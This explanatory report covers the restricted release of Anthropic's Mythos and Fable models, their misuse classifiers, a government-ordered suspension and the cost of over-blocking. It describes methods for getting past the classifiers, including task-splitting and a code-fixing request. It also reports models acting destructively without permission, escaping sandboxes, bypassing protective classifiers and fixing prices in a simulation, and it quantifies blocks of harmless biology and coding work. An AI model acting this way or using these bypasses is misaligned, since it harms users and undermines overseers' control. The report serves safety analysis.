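Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models show how one developer responded when a model's abilities exceeded its safeguards. In April 2026 the company decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organizations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity.

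The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to hold the model back, according to a footnote in the company's system card. The card's assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and rated the catastrophic risks as low. It did not cover ordinary cyberattacks, which were the main reason for holding the model back. The decision is evidence that Anthropic will restrict a model even when no rule requires it, but also that its written policy is a poor guide to what it will do.

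The restriction was also partial. Anthropic used the model internally and sold access to it at more than twice the price it later set for Fable 5. By early June it had expanded Glasswing from about 50 organizations to about 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

### The June release

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Both versions have the same weights, but Fable has extra classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and the development of frontier AI.

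Suppose one user asks Fable to fix a login page, and another asks it to turn a known flaw in a web server into a working attack. A probe, a small program that reads patterns in the model's internal activity, checks both requests. The probe doesn't flag the first request, so Fable answers it, and the user gets the same help Mythos would have given. The probe flags the second request and passes it to another classifier, a language model, and the two make the final decision together.

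If the classifiers block the request, Anthropic's apps send it to the weaker Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards, and notify the user of the switch. Software developers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a switch to another model. The person asking about the web server may own it and want to test its defences, but the classifiers are designed to block work that could be used for attack or defence.

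Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. Anthropic said its safeguards had improved. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. But it wrote in its launch announcement that it had made the classifiers overly broad to release the model "both safely and quickly".

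Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that the release was partly a competitive move. He also thought it would help defenders, because a tool available to only 200 organizations "barely moves the needle for the industry".

One of the new safeguards originally made Fable's answers less effective when someone used it to develop frontier AI, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. It did this without switching models or notifying the user. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic replaced them with a visible switch to an Opus model. Secret limits increase a developer's control over its model but reduce users' control, because users can't tell a deliberately weakened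 answer from an ordinary bad one.

### How well the classifiers resisted attack

Before the launch, Anthropic tested whether an automated attacker could get several models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker could split a task into innocent-looking pieces and start again whenever a safeguard blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

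Human attackers also had trouble. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found two methods that worked, each for only one task. However, they could not heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

The UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a technique that made Fable answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one. Anthropic had said that the safeguards were not perfect, but that it expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

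### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

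The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that recalling a model over such a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to everyone. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process.

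Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration. If so, the technique gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere.

The company said that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique had worked only on borderline requests. This is a reasonable defence of the release, but someone may be able to extend a technique that works on borderline requests to more harmful ones. The institute's testers had extended their own technique in this way, from single questions to several steps of an attack.

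On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. Fable went back on sale the next day. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards.

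The episode also showed that Anthropic could withdraw a model from all its customers within a day. Because it controlled access to the model, it did not need the model to accept being switched off. Anthropic could not withdraw a copy running on someone else's computers in this way.

### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic said that Fable's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure includes requests the company meant to block, so the rate of mistakes was lower. But most of the affected users were probably harmless. For example, if 1 session in 1,000 were malicious (an invented figure) and the classifiers caught every one, a 5% trigger rate would mean that about 98% of the interrupted sessions were harmless.

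The burden fell very unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and test results. It said that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Separating dangerous questions from legitimate ones is difficult because useful research can involve dangerous substances. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

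The company has since narrowed the safeguards several times:

| Version | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, July | New classifier for the Amazon technique | More harmless coding requests blocked |
| Fable 5, August | Rewritten rules for biology | About 85% fewer biology requests switched to another model |
| Fable 5.1 | Users may search for software flaws, but not develop attacks | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
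| Fable 5.2, November | Further reductions in both areas | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Not all of these reductions come from better accuracy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the fall in cybersecurity interventions to allowing searches for flaws, which the company had previously blocked. After the August update, professional research in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to an Opus model. Researchers in those areas need Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to people and organizations it has vetted. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's while blocking far less.

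Because the two versions have the same weights, comparing them measures unusually directly how much the safeguards reduce capability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When a safeguard was triggered, a weaker Opus model did the work, which probably explains much of the gap.

Unlike the safety tax, the loss from a classifier is limited to the requests it blocks and does not extend to unrelated reasoning problems. The product loses some capability even though the underlying model keeps its own. Fable is therefore strong evidence that a developer can limit what users do with a model without retraining it.

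### Misuse and overreach

Fable's classifiers are designed to stop people from misusing the model, and they stop the model's own overreach only when it falls in a blocked area. Cyberattacks are blocked, so the classifiers would have stopped the first three security-test incidents that Anthropic disclosed. Deleting a customer's database during ordinary programming work probably would not trigger them.

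No classifier switched the task to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 fixed prices in Andon Labs' business simulation. Anthropic ran part of its behavioural audit, about 440 investigations, with the safeguards on. In these, Fable 5 was harder to misuse than Opus 4.8, and over half of the conversations switched models. But the investigations covered only attempts at misuse, so they don't measure how far the safeguards reduce overreach.

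Another test suggests that overreach needed attention. Anthropic took records of programming sessions in which Claude models had done something destructive without adequate permission, cut each record just before that point, and let other models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8. Its actions also tended to do wider damage, such as changing a shared database instead of local code, and more often bypassed protections. Overall, Anthropic flagged such behaviour in only 1–2% of sessions. A Fable user doing ordinary programming would get the same model as Mythos 5, because nothing in the request would cause a switch to Opus 4.8.

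Anthropic has other safeguards for this problem, including classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent work with fewer interruptions. The company found that Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass these classifiers. The large fall in sandbox escapes between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 appeared in the version with fewer misuse safeguards, so it probably came from changes to the model itself rather than from those safeguards. Limits added around a model can therefore do a lot to control how people use it, but controlling what the model does on its own initiative still seems to depend heavily on training.

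### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had restricted a model in a different way in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It first published a version about a twelfth of the size, then two larger ones. It released the full model after nine months, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

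Both companies released something weaker first and used the delay to learn about the risks. But OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so anyone could run the model on their own computer and remove any filter. To limit what people could do, OpenAI had to give them a less capable model. Anthropic could sell its strongest model and still withhold some of the model's abilities, because every request passed through systems the company controlled. It could also tighten the limits after release, as it did in June, whereas OpenAI could not have restricted weights that people had already downloaded.

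Fable's limits therefore depend on the weights staying secret. Anthropic judged that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not believe such states were prioritizing this. Limits built into the weights would offer some protection even if the weights were stolen. While training the 5.2 models, Anthropic restricted their gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. It says those skills ended up roughly level with Opus 5.5's, and that related abilities such as agentic coding did not suffer.
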